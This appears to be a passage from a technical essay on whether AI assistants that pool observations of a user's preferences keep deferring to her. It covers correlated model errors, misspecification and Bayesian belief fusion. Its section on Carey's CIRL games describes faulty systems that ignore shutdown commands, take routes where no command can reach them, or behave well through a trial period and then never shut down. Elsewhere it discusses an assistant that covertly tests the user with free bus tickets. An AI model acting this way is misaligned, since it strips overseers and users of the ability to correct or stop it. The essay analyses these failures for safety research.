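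For a person who sometimes errs, Δ still falls on average, provided that her errors depend only on U. But Δ can now be negative, in which case the agent doesn't ask. If the woman is wrong one time in ten, the assistant values asking her at −0.33 when the odds are 108 to 1, and at 1.5 after the news about the rent. Before that news, the option of asking her has value only because such news might arrive. So more data can make it more useful to have a fallible person available, while reducing the average benefit of consulting her every time.

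### Observations that are informative only together

A designer could try to preserve deference by making sure that each agent knows nothing useful that the person doesn't. Each agent's observations would then be redundant, in Garber and colleagues' terms, and its optimal policy would be always to wait. But this precaution can fail when agents pool their observations.

Suppose that two years ago the woman looked through her storage unit and answered one question, which was equally likely to be "Do you want to keep these?" or "Shall we get rid of these?" The calendar assistant has a record of only the question, and the flat assistant has a record of only the answer, yes or no. She has forgotten the conversation and remembers the contents imperfectly, so if someone asks her now, she will be right nine times in ten. She was equally likely to want the contents kept or cleared. Clearing the unit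 is worth 1 if she wanted it cleared and −1 if she wanted the contents kept.

Neither the question alone nor her yes alone reveals anything about her wishes, because a yes to one question means the opposite of a yes to the other. Each assistant's observation is therefore redundant, and each does best by waiting for her, with an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. When they pool the question and the answer, they know exactly what she wanted. They can then clear the unit in the good case and leave it alone in the bad one, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Her observation is now redundant, and asking her would only introduce mistakes. If they passed both records to her instead, the payoff would also be 0.5 and she would still make the decision.

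Computer scientists call this structure *parity*, because the result depends on whether two facts match, not on either fact alone. Liang gives an abstract example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. One agent learns whether the state is in the first or second half of the list, the other learns whether it is odd or even, and both want to know whether it is one of 1 and 4 rather than 2 or 3. Each agent alone assigns this a probability of one half, but they can be certain if they share what they observed. If they shared only their probabilities, both would stay at one half.

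Real observations of preferences rarely fit together so perfectly, but many records need context to interpret. An assistant with no record of last time learns little from a message such as "the same as last time, please." A designer who limits what each agent learns therefore has to consider what the agents could learn by combining their records, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of agents.

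### What happens with unlimited data

Several theorems describe where beliefs end up as observations accumulate. The broadest, proved by Joseph Doob in 1949, gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates around the true value with probability 1, a property called *posterior consistency*. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out the assumptions. The true value is drawn from the agent's prior. The observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on the true value in a way the agent knows. The value is also *identifiable*, meaning that no two possible values produce the same distribution of observations.

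In the proof, the agent's expectation of any quantity with a finite average is a martingale as data arrive, meaning its expected next value always equals its current one. Martingales of this kind converge, in this case to the expectation given all the data. An infinite record is enough to determine how often each kind of observation occurs, and by identifiability only one value fits those frequencies, so the limit is the truth. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) includes a version in which the posterior variance also converges. In the off-switch game, σ² therefore goes to zero, and the range of means at which an agent waits for a fallible person shrinks to nothing.

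A well-known weakness of the theorem is that it guarantees success only for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability 1. If an agent starts out certain that U is zero, that set may contain only zero, and the theorem holds even though the agent never learns anything. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) criticises Doob's approach because it does not show whether a particular value belongs to the set. Miller replies that this matters little for many practical models. If a finite list of numbers describes the unknown value and the prior has positive density everywhere, the values outside the set have zero volume. When the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, these exceptions can be numerous even under a prior that looks sensible. The value of one action is a single number, but a person's preferences over everything an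 agent might do could well have infinitely many dimensions.

A later theorem by Lorraine Schwartz (1965) applies to a specific true value. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from distant values given enough data.

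Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in well-behaved models with finitely many unknowns becomes approximately Gaussian as n grows, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the prior ceases to matter. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces results on posterior consistency back to Laplace. Many other models behave like the Gaussian one once n is large, so the earlier calculation approximately applies to them too. The agents then wait for a fallible person only when their estimate of U is within about s²/(2βn) of zero. With a hundred observations in the numerical example, that distance is 0.01, so they would still consult her, but only about things that hardly matter to her.

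A theorem that Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 limits how long different priors can keep agents in disagreement if the agents share their data. QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem, *Merging of Opinions*, considers two agents who observe the same endless stream of data. If they agree on which events are impossible, their predictions *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. Both agents are certain in advance that this will happen. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that a condition of this kind is also essentially necessary. A designer who wanted the agents to disagree indefinitely would therefore have to make one of them rule out something that another considers possible, and an agent that has wrongly ruled something out can't learn that it is true.

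Merging means that the agents agree about what they will see next, but they can still be wrong about what the person wants. Merging requires them to interpret the data in the same way. Liang describes a result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2015) in which even a very small doubt about how the data arise can prevent agents from ever agreeing.

### When the lost uncertainty does no harm

If the model is right and the agents have learned the truth, people lose nothing when the uncertainty disappears, because the agents do what the person would have approved and nothing she would have vetoed. Before that point, Δ is her average loss when the agents don't ask her, provided that she never errs and their beliefs are correct. After ten observations in the numerical example, this loss is 0.017, so an assistant would arguably help her by sparing her the question.

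If the model is wrong, Δ measures only what the agents think her veto is worth. Liang gives an example in which an agent grows more confident as its model fits the evidence worse. The agent is sure that a signal takes the value a with probability q if A is true and 1 − q if B is true, where 1/2 < q < 1. It then sees nothing but a's. A longer run is less likely under either hypothesis, but the agent becomes more certain of A because the run is always more likely under A than under B. It also becomes more confident that future signals will take the other value with probability 1 − q.

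The money assistant could make the same kind of mistake with its colleagues' reports. Perhaps the woman turned down her friend's offer because the van was too small, and bought the table and sofa for a tenant. The reports would then be no evidence about the stored furniture, the correct odds would still be 3 to 1, and her veto would be worth 2. The assistant values the veto at 0.07, so if asking her would lower the payoff by 0.1, it clears the unit without asking.

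## What pooled data cannot settle

More data would not necessarily have corrected the money assistant's mistake. If the other assistants all misread the woman in the same way, their reports will repeat the error. If their model of her leaves out what she actually wants, evidence can't lead them to it. And if two different wishes would make her behave in the same way, the assistants can't tell which one she has by watching her. They may therefore share everything they have seen and still not know what she wants. They will ask her only if they are still unsure and expect her answer to help.

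### Errors that agents have in common

The calculation for pooled observations assumed that each agent's error was independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the three assistants have all read the same inventory of the storage unit, which the removal firm filled in carelessly. Part of the error is then common to all of them, and agent i observes

xᵢ = U + c + eᵢ

where c is the shared error and eᵢ is the agent's own. Let c have variance ρs² and each eᵢ variance (1 − ρ)s², all with mean 0 and independent of each other. A single observation still has error variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ.

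When n agents average their observations, their own errors gradually cancel but the shared error stays. The error variance of the average is

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/n = s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

An average of m independent observations would have error variance s²/m. The n correlated observations are therefore worth as much as m independent ones, where

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the *effective number of sources*. It equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1, and it never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand agents to slightly less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this type in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low". They also found that the value of adding sources can level off well below the value of perfect information.

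For agents that know about the correlation, m replaces n in the condition for waiting:

m|x̄| ≤ s² / (2β)

The left side now can't exceed |x̄|/ρ, no matter how large n is. With the same numbers as before (s² = 1, β = 0.5 and an average observation of 0.4), the threshold for acting is 1. At ρ = 0.5 the left side stays below 0.8, so the agents wait no matter how many of them pool their observations. Agents that wrongly assume independence calculate 1.2 after three observations and act without asking.

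The two groups also disagree about the risk. With a prior variance of 1, they estimate the chance that the action would harm the woman as follows.

| Observations pooled | Effective number | Chance of harm if agents model the correlation | Chance of harm if they assume independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 35% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 32% | 0.003% |

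Shared errors don't always preserve deference. If the average observation were 0.6, even agents that model the correlation would act once more than five of them had pooled their observations. Under their own prior, the chance that they wait is 52% after one observation and falls towards 32% as they pool more. The average value of asking a person who never errs starts at 0.40 and falls to 0.07, so neither figure reaches zero.

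The remaining doubt supports deference because the woman knows U and the agents know only U + c. Her answer can correct an error they all made. Asking her would not help if she had forgotten what was in the unit and consulted the same careless inventory, because her answer would also contain c.

### How far language models share errors

Language-model assistants have other reasons to make the same mistakes, since developers train the models on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often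 when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Several researchers have since applied the formula for the effective number to groups of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a larger group with the same correlation could not be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimous and wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

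Newer models do no better on this measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was preferable, a task closer to learning what people want. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each agreed with the reference answers more than 90% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, though they were individually much less accurate. Mixing frontier and small models raised the effective number to 3.8, but the majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier models alone.

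In numerical estimation, agents can share nearly all of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates from 15 open-weight models. They split each error into the model's overall bias, an error shared by all the model's answers to the same question, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer. The error shared within a question made up about 91% of the error variance. Thirty copies of one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent agents, and averaging their answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate made a team's answers almost identical without reducing the shared error. An agent that treated this agreement as independent confirmation would be much too confident.

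None of these experiments measured errors about one particular person's wishes, where correlations could be higher or lower. But if assistants' readings of the woman's wishes had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, and the agents in the example knew about the correlation, they would again never act without her.

To find mistakes they share, the assistants need some cases where they can check their answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this. When the assistants are estimating what a person wants, she is the obvious source of such examples, so asking her can also reveal their shared mistakes. If they have the same bias every time, such as always overestimating how much she likes to tidy up, a few answers from her would reveal it, and they could then correct for it and have less reason to ask. If the error differs from question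 to question, her past answers won't correct the next one. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried a simple recalibration on questions with known answers. It removed the models' overall bias but not their question-specific errors, which suggests that past answers would not fully replace asking her again.

Asking a person is less useful if models and people make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Across five topics, the models' biases closely resembled those of human forecasters on questions resolved before the launch of ChatGPT, and Spiro suggests that the models inherited them from human writing. The evidence for inheritance is thin, because it covers only five topics and the resemblance disappeared for later questions. A person also probably knows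 more about her own wishes than about future events. Still, an assistant that had learned common misconceptions about savings accounts would get little help from a person who held them too.

### Models that leave out the truth

Agents that model a shared error correctly know what they don't know. A wrong model can instead remove their doubt completely. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses even if none of them is true. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes this set as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

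D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

Here P(y) is the true probability of an observation y, Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all possible observations. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for models with infinitely many unknowns.

Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. The average logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their divergences from the true distribution, so the odds in favour of the less inaccurate hypothesis grow exponentially, even if its predictions are also poor.

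*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates the effect with a coin that the observer believes lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Similarly, suppose the woman's assistants believe that she attends either 20% or 80% of the shows at her local theatre, with equal probability. They could buy her an annual pass, which pays off if she attends more than 70%. The pass is worth −5 to her if she attends 20% and 1 if she attends 80%. She actually attends 60%, so the pass is worth −1 to her and she would refuse it if asked.

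Each show she attends multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 4, and each show she misses divides them by 4. An assistant with a record of her attending six of ten shows reaches odds of 16 to 1. It would probably buy the pass if it had to decide alone, but asking a person who never errs is still worth 0.29 to it. If ten assistants pool such records, the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Asking is then worth almost nothing to them, although her veto would save her 1.

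If she had an even chance of attending each show, the two hypotheses would be equally wrong, but the assistants would usually still become confident in one of them. After 100 shows, the numbers attended and missed are equal in only 8% of cases. In the rest, the assistants favour one hypothesis by at least 16 to 1. With more shows, the favoured hypothesis can change. Berk noted that a posterior need not converge to anything when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* adds that in some models with infinitely many unknowns, the posterior can stay concentrated on bad hypotheses forever, moving from one to another.

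Pooling also makes this mistake easier to detect. If the woman attended 80% of shows, attending only 60 out of 100 would be five standard deviations below the expected number, while attending six out of ten would not be unusual. But Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so the assistants must test the whole model separately and have a fallback if it fails, such as asking her.

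### Carey's examples

The theatre assistants had the wrong range of possible habits, but an error in how an agent turns preferences into payoffs can be harder to notice. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes games in which a person recommends actions to an AI system, which infers her preferences and decides for itself. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action's value depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. In one case in ten, a programmer has put the wrong sign into the system's reward function.

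| θ | True value of the risky action | Value in the faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 |

A faulty system takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. Like the money assistant with the old savings account, it has no reason to ask. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than she can gain in the other cases.

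Giving her a shutdown command before the damage occurs makes no difference, since the faulty system expects 0 from shutting down and more from continuing. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the command, the person can achieve an expected payoff of 0.9. She recommends the safe action and shuts the system down if it does something else.
- If the system can take a route on which no command can reach it, a faulty system takes that route, because she might press the button on the other one.
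- If shutting down earns a reward of 100, a correctly programmed system also heads for the button, and she gets nothing from it.
- If shutting down earns exactly what the system would have expected from continuing, its behaviour depends on trifles. It allows shutdown when avoiding the button costs 0.01 and avoids the button when doing so gains 0.01.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these games, because it requires the agent to have a correct posterior over the person's preferences. Sharing observations would make matters worse, because as a faulty system becomes sure that θ is 1, the value it expects from the risky action rises from an average of 28 to 54. If all the agents are copies of one program, they all have the wrong sign. An agent from another developer might have the right sign and value the same action at −50. But pooling observations would not reveal this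 disagreement, because the agents share what the person said and did, not how they interpret it.

Despite these examples, uncertainty can still help against programming errors. Suppose the faulty system knows that θ is 1, but assigns a probability of 1 in 20 to having the wrong sign and expects the person to issue the right command 99 times out of 100. Her order to shut down is then 99 times as likely if the sign is wrong, so it raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 99:19. Continuing now has an expected value of about −33, so the system obeys, but only because its small initial doubt was about the actual error.

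Carey replies that designers would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with such a broad set of possibilities. Testing also misses some errors. In another of his games, a system follows the person's recommendations for a trial period, then decides whether it has predicted them well. It can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, and it performs the worse one whenever it tries to perform either. The person always recommends the better action, so the system's predictions look perfect. After the trial period it performs the worse action every time, so if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

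Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole value-learning system being correct. He chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 himself, so the games are little evidence of how often such failures would occur. But they show that an agent can be uncertain, learn from the person and still ignore her for a reason that more data won't remove.

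### Different wishes behind the same behaviour

Even with a correct model and no errors, the agents' pooled evidence may fit several preferences. Suppose the woman walks to work every morning instead of taking the bus. She may enjoy the walk, or she may only want to save the fare. The flat assistant can sign a lease on a flat next to her office. Moving there would be worth 1 to her, minus her enjoyment of the walk. That enjoyment is 2 if she likes walking and 0 if she only wants to save the fare, so the lease is worth −1 or 1.

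If both explanations are equally likely, asking a person who never errs is worth 0.5. The value stays at 0.5 even if a hundred assistants watch her walk to work for ten years, because she would have walked every day under either explanation. Pooling can't reduce this doubt as long as everyone observes the same choice under the same conditions, but she can settle it with one answer.

Researchers describe such ambiguity with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The *feasible set* contains all the reward functions that fit the evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence as a constraint. For example, if the agents assume the woman chooses optimally, her walks rule out every reward function under which she should have taken the bus. The feasible set for several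 pieces of evidence is the intersection of their separate sets, so another record of the same choice leaves it unchanged.

Lazzati and Metelli measure how much the ambiguity matters for a decision by finding the choice whose worst-case loss is smallest. If the flat assistant signs the lease, the woman may be 1 unit worse off than if it had not. If it doesn't sign, she may miss a gain of 1 unit. Neither choice guarantees a loss below 1 unit, no matter how many mornings the assistant has observed. The same ambiguity might not matter when the assistant is deciding which shoes to buy her.

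Ambiguity also arises when people plan ahead. Suppose someone chooses between actions with the same error pattern as in the off-switch game, so that she usually picks the one with the best long-term consequences. If p(a|s) is the chance that she chooses action a in situation s, every reward function that explains her choices has the form

r(s, a) = β log p(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation, γ is how much she values the next step relative to the present one, and V(s) is how well she expects to do from situation s onwards. With enough data, observers can learn p exactly. But they can choose any value of V for each situation and get a reward function that explains the same behaviour.

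Suppose someone buys flour on Saturdays and bakes bread on Sundays, and gives about equal weight to what happens on each day. Perhaps she finds buying flour a chore (−1), likes fresh bread (2) and doesn't mind letting the flour go stale (0). Adding 2 to the value of buying flour and subtracting 2 from both Sunday outcomes gives another explanation, in which she enjoys buying flour (1), doesn't care about bread (0) and hates waste (−2). She makes the same choices in both cases, but an assistant considering whether to order fresh bread from a bakery would need to know which explanation is right.

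### Observing other environments and other people

A change in circumstances can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior in one environment. If the bus company offers free travel for a week and the woman still walks, she isn't doing it to save the fare. If she takes the bus, saving the fare is probably why she usually walks. The money assistant may have seen her only at home, while the calendar assistant has seen her on holiday in a city with free buses. Their records may settle the matter only when combined, like the question and the answer about the storage unit. Asking her about the lease would then have no value if the model is right.

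Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if a learner can choose which environments to observe a person in, a small number of well-chosen ones can reveal her reward function as completely as behaviour can. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can determine her reward function up to a constant.

The formula for r shows why. In a second environment she has the same reward function, but her actions lead to different situations, so both her choices and V change. Equating the two expressions for r gives one equation for each action in each situation. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine V in both, except for a constant that doesn't affect her choices. If they don't differ, the equations repeat each other. In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues extended this approach to several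 people with the same reward function and gave an exact test of whether their environments differ enough.

Observing more people can also help within one environment if they behave differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect people. The agent knows an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal. The feasible set contains the reward functions consistent with all these limits, so adding a person can shrink it but never enlarge it.

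Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a new person is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / Z

where ε is the limit on her shortfall, α is the share of her time that she spends on actions the others never took in those situations, and Z is the number of combinations of situation and action that the others covered. Rewards are scaled to add up to 1 over all combinations. If earlier people covered 20 combinations and a newcomer spends half her time on new ones, she is certain to rule something out if her shortfall is below 0.025. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and someone who repeats what the others did can't meet it.

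Data from any number of people cannot rule out the reward function that gives every action in every situation the same reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The possibility that this function is correct gives an agent no reason to defer, because no decision would then help or harm anyone.

Combining data from different people also requires that they want the same things. The woman's neighbour takes the free bus and her colleague walks because he has a dog, but neither fact shows why she walks. If her assistants assume that all three have the same preferences, they may rule out her real ones. The same can happen in Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' method if the agent sets someone's limit too low. The feasible set then excludes the true reward function, and adding data from more people can't restore it.

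### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these methods need an assumption about how a person's behaviour relates to her wishes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 how much depends on this assumption. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions. The woman's walking is consistent with a love of walking and a rational planner, a hatred of walking and a planner that always picks the worst option, or no preference at all and a planner that chooses walking regardless of the rewards.

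Each of these explanations can fit her behaviour in every environment, so free buses don't help to separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour, and the reasonable one may be more complicated.

A misunderstanding can change a decision even if it is much less extreme than the implausible idea that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. Suppose the buses become free permanently and she walks on 77% of days. With the error pattern from the off-switch game, her enjoyment of the walk is then about 1.2β. If β is 1, she would lose 1.2 by moving next to the office, and the lease is worth −0.2 to her. If β is 0.75, she would lose only 0.9, and the lease is worth 0.1. Observing more such days gives the agents a more accurate percentage, but it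 doesn't show whether she likes walking moderately and chooses carefully or likes it more and chooses carelessly.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the common assumptions about how behaviour depends on preferences can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors. So Berk's result also applies to preferences, and agents that pool a lot of behavioural data may become certain of the wrong preferences.

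The woman can resolve the doubt about β by saying whether she wants the new flat, but her answer is also behaviour, so the agents need some assumption about how it relates to her wishes. If they thought it equally likely that she always says what she wants and that she always says the opposite, they would learn nothing from her answer. They would have to act on an average of the possibilities, as with any doubt that nobody can resolve. Asking is useful if they have grounds to trust her considered answers more than her habits. Someone who walks to work from habit, for instance, may still give a sensible answer when she thinks about where to live.

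She can also answer questions about situations that no agent has observed. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a stated preference between two courses of events also constrains the reward function. If she says "I would rather keep my walk than live next to the office", the assistants can rule out the explanations under which the lease would be good for her, even though she has never lived near an office. If they could only observe her, they would need to find or create circumstances in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

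They may be able to do that without asking her anything. The money assistant could give her a week of free bus tickets and see whether she uses them. This might disturb her less than a question would and, under its model, be just as informative. The assistants would then use her choice to decide where she would live, though she would think she was choosing how to get to work.

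## Exchanging beliefs and observing each other's choices

If the calendar assistant says only that it is 95% sure the woman wants her furniture gone, or clears something out without asking her, the money assistant has to infer what evidence led to that number or choice. If it infers wrongly, it can become much more confident than the agents' combined evidence justifies.

### Agreement without sharing data

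In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved the basic result about exchanged beliefs: if two agents start from the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence. A fact is *common knowledge* between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The proof represents each agent's evidence by sorting the possible states of the world into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. The smallest set of states that is commonly known to contain the true one consists of whole groups of the first agent. The first agent must have the same posterior, q₁, in each of these groups, or q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event within the whole set is therefore also q₁. By the same reasoning, it is the second agent's posterior, q₂, so the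 two posteriors are equal.

Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example from Aumann, applied here to the furniture, there are four equally likely states, and the woman wants the furniture gone in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. The calendar assistant knows only that the state is 1 or 2, so its probability that she wants the furniture gone is 1/2. The flat assistant knows only that the state is not 4, so its probability is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the flat assistant can't be sure that the calendar assistant has done so.

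They can resolve this by taking turns to announce their probabilities:

- The calendar assistant announces 1/2. It would have done so in any state, so the flat assistant learns nothing.
- The flat assistant announces 1/3, which rules out state 4.
- The calendar assistant announces 1/2 again. In state 3 it would now have announced 0, so this rules out state 3.
- The flat assistant is left with states 1 and 2 and moves to 1/2.

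Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate their 1982 proof that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Announcements can only rule states out, and the agents eventually run out of states to exclude. But the agents may seem to agree long before the exchange is over. In one of the paper's examples, both agents announce 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. If 1/4 was low enough to keep them from acting, an observer might wrongly conclude that they would keep holding back.

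Agreement removes the *spread across agents* (how far they differ from each other), but each agent can remain unsure. In the four-state example, the flat assistant ends up less sure than it began. If an action is worth either 1 or −1, the value to this assistant of asking a person who never errs rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Announcements that reveal nothing

As in the parity example, agents may learn nothing from each other's probabilities even when their combined data would settle the question. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes two people who each roll a die in secret and consider whether they rolled the same number. Both put the probability at 1/6 whatever they rolled, so announcing that probability reveals nothing. If one announces the roll instead, the other knows whether the numbers match.

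The woman's assistants could be in the same position. Suppose she rents six storage units and wants one of them cleared. The money assistant knows which one, and the flat assistant knows which unit the removal van has stopped at. If every combination is equally likely, each assistant gives a probability of 1/6 that the van is at the right unit. Clearing that unit is worth 4 to her, and clearing a wrong one is worth −8. The assistants won't give the order without asking her, and asking is worth 4/6. Exchanging probabilities doesn't change that value. If they exchange unit numbers, they learn whether the van is at the right unit, so asking her is then worth nothing.

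A designer who lets agents share only probabilities could not rely on this. In the review's next example, the dice are slightly unfair, with chances between 16.4% and 17.0% for the six faces. An agent that announces 17.0% reveals its roll, so the exchange is as informative as pooling the data. Rounding every announcement to the nearest 5% would hide the roll again, but it would also remove much useful information in other cases.

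### Three rules for combining beliefs

Working backwards from an announcement to the evidence behind it is difficult, so engineers often use a fixed formula. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, survey the main ones. Let q₁ to q_K be the beliefs of K agents, p their shared prior, and w₁ to w_K weights that add up to 1. The combined belief q is then one of the following, where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1":

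| Rule | Combined belief | Variance if the agents' beliefs are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | q = Σ wₖqₖ | Σ wₖ[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] |
| Logarithmic pooling | q ∝ Π qₖ^wₖ | 1 / Σ(wₖ/σₖ²) |
| Multiplication with the prior divided out | q ∝ p^(1−K) Π qₖ | 1 / (Σ 1/σₖ² − (K − 1)/σ₀²) |

Here μ is the mean of the combined belief and σ₀² the variance of the prior, which is also Gaussian.

Suppose the calendar and flat assistants both start with odds of 3 to 1 that the woman wants the furniture gone. Each has one piece of evidence that is six times as likely if she does, so each reaches 18 to 1, or about 95%. Linear and logarithmic pooling both leave the odds at 18 to 1. Multiplying the two assistants' odds and dividing by the prior odds gives 18 × 18 / 3, or 108 to 1, which is what they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Koliander and colleagues prove that this rule recovers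 the correct posterior whenever the agents' observations are independent given the truth.

The rules differ more when the agents disagree. Suppose the prior for U has mean 0 and variance 1, and two agents have Gaussian beliefs with variance 1/2 and means 1 and −1. Before they combine their beliefs, each agent values asking a person who never errs at only 0.025. With equal weights, all three rules give a combined mean of 0, but only linear pooling turns the disagreement between the agents into uncertainty within each of them. It gives a variance of 1.5 and raises the value of asking to 0.53. Logarithmic pooling gives a variance of 0.5 and a value of 0.28, and multiplication gives a variance of 0.33 and a value of 0.23.

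Because Δ is concave, its value for any linear pool is at least the weighted average of its values for the individual agents. But linear pooling prevents agents with independent evidence from becoming more confident when they agree.

Logarithmic pooling has a weakness that Koliander and colleagues call a "veto property". If one agent assigns a possibility zero probability, the combined belief does too, whatever the others think. The other assistants would lose their reason to ask the woman whether she wants her furniture if just one had wrongly ruled it out. Under linear pooling, the others' doubt would survive in proportion to their weights.

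### Counting evidence twice

Dividing by the prior is easy to forget. Suppose two agents share a prior for U with mean 0 and precision 1, and each makes one observation of 0.4, also with precision 1. Each agent's posterior then has mean 0.2 and precision 2. Together they have one prior and two observations, so their combined precision should be 3. If they multiply their posteriors without dividing by the prior, they reach 4 because they count the prior twice. If they then exchange these new beliefs and multiply again, they reach 8, although neither has observed anything new.

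| Method | Precision | μ | Choice if β = 0.5 | Δ if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide out the prior | 3 | 0.27 | wait | 0.121 |
| Multiply the posteriors | 4 | 0.20 | wait | 0.115 |
| Multiply, then repeat the exchange | 8 | 0.20 | act | 0.063 |
| Covariance intersection | 2 | 0.20 | wait | 0.193 |

The agents wait if the mean times the precision is at most 1/(2β), which is 1 here. The prior has mean zero, so counting it twice leaves this product at 0.8, and they still wait. Counting the observations twice doubles the product to 1.6, and they stop waiting. Every further exchange doubles the precision. After five exchanges, they put the chance that the action would harm the person at 5%, although their evidence supports 32%.

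Engineers who work on networks of sensors know this problem as *double counting* or *rumor propagation*. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, give the exact remedy, which is to divide by the belief that follows from whatever data the two agents have in common:

q ∝ q_a q_b / q_common

Before the first exchange, the agents have only the prior in common, so the combined precision is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Before a second exchange, they have everything in common, so the precision stays at 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. But subtracting what they have in common requires the agents to track where every part of each belief came from, which is cumbersome in a large network and impossible with an imported summary.

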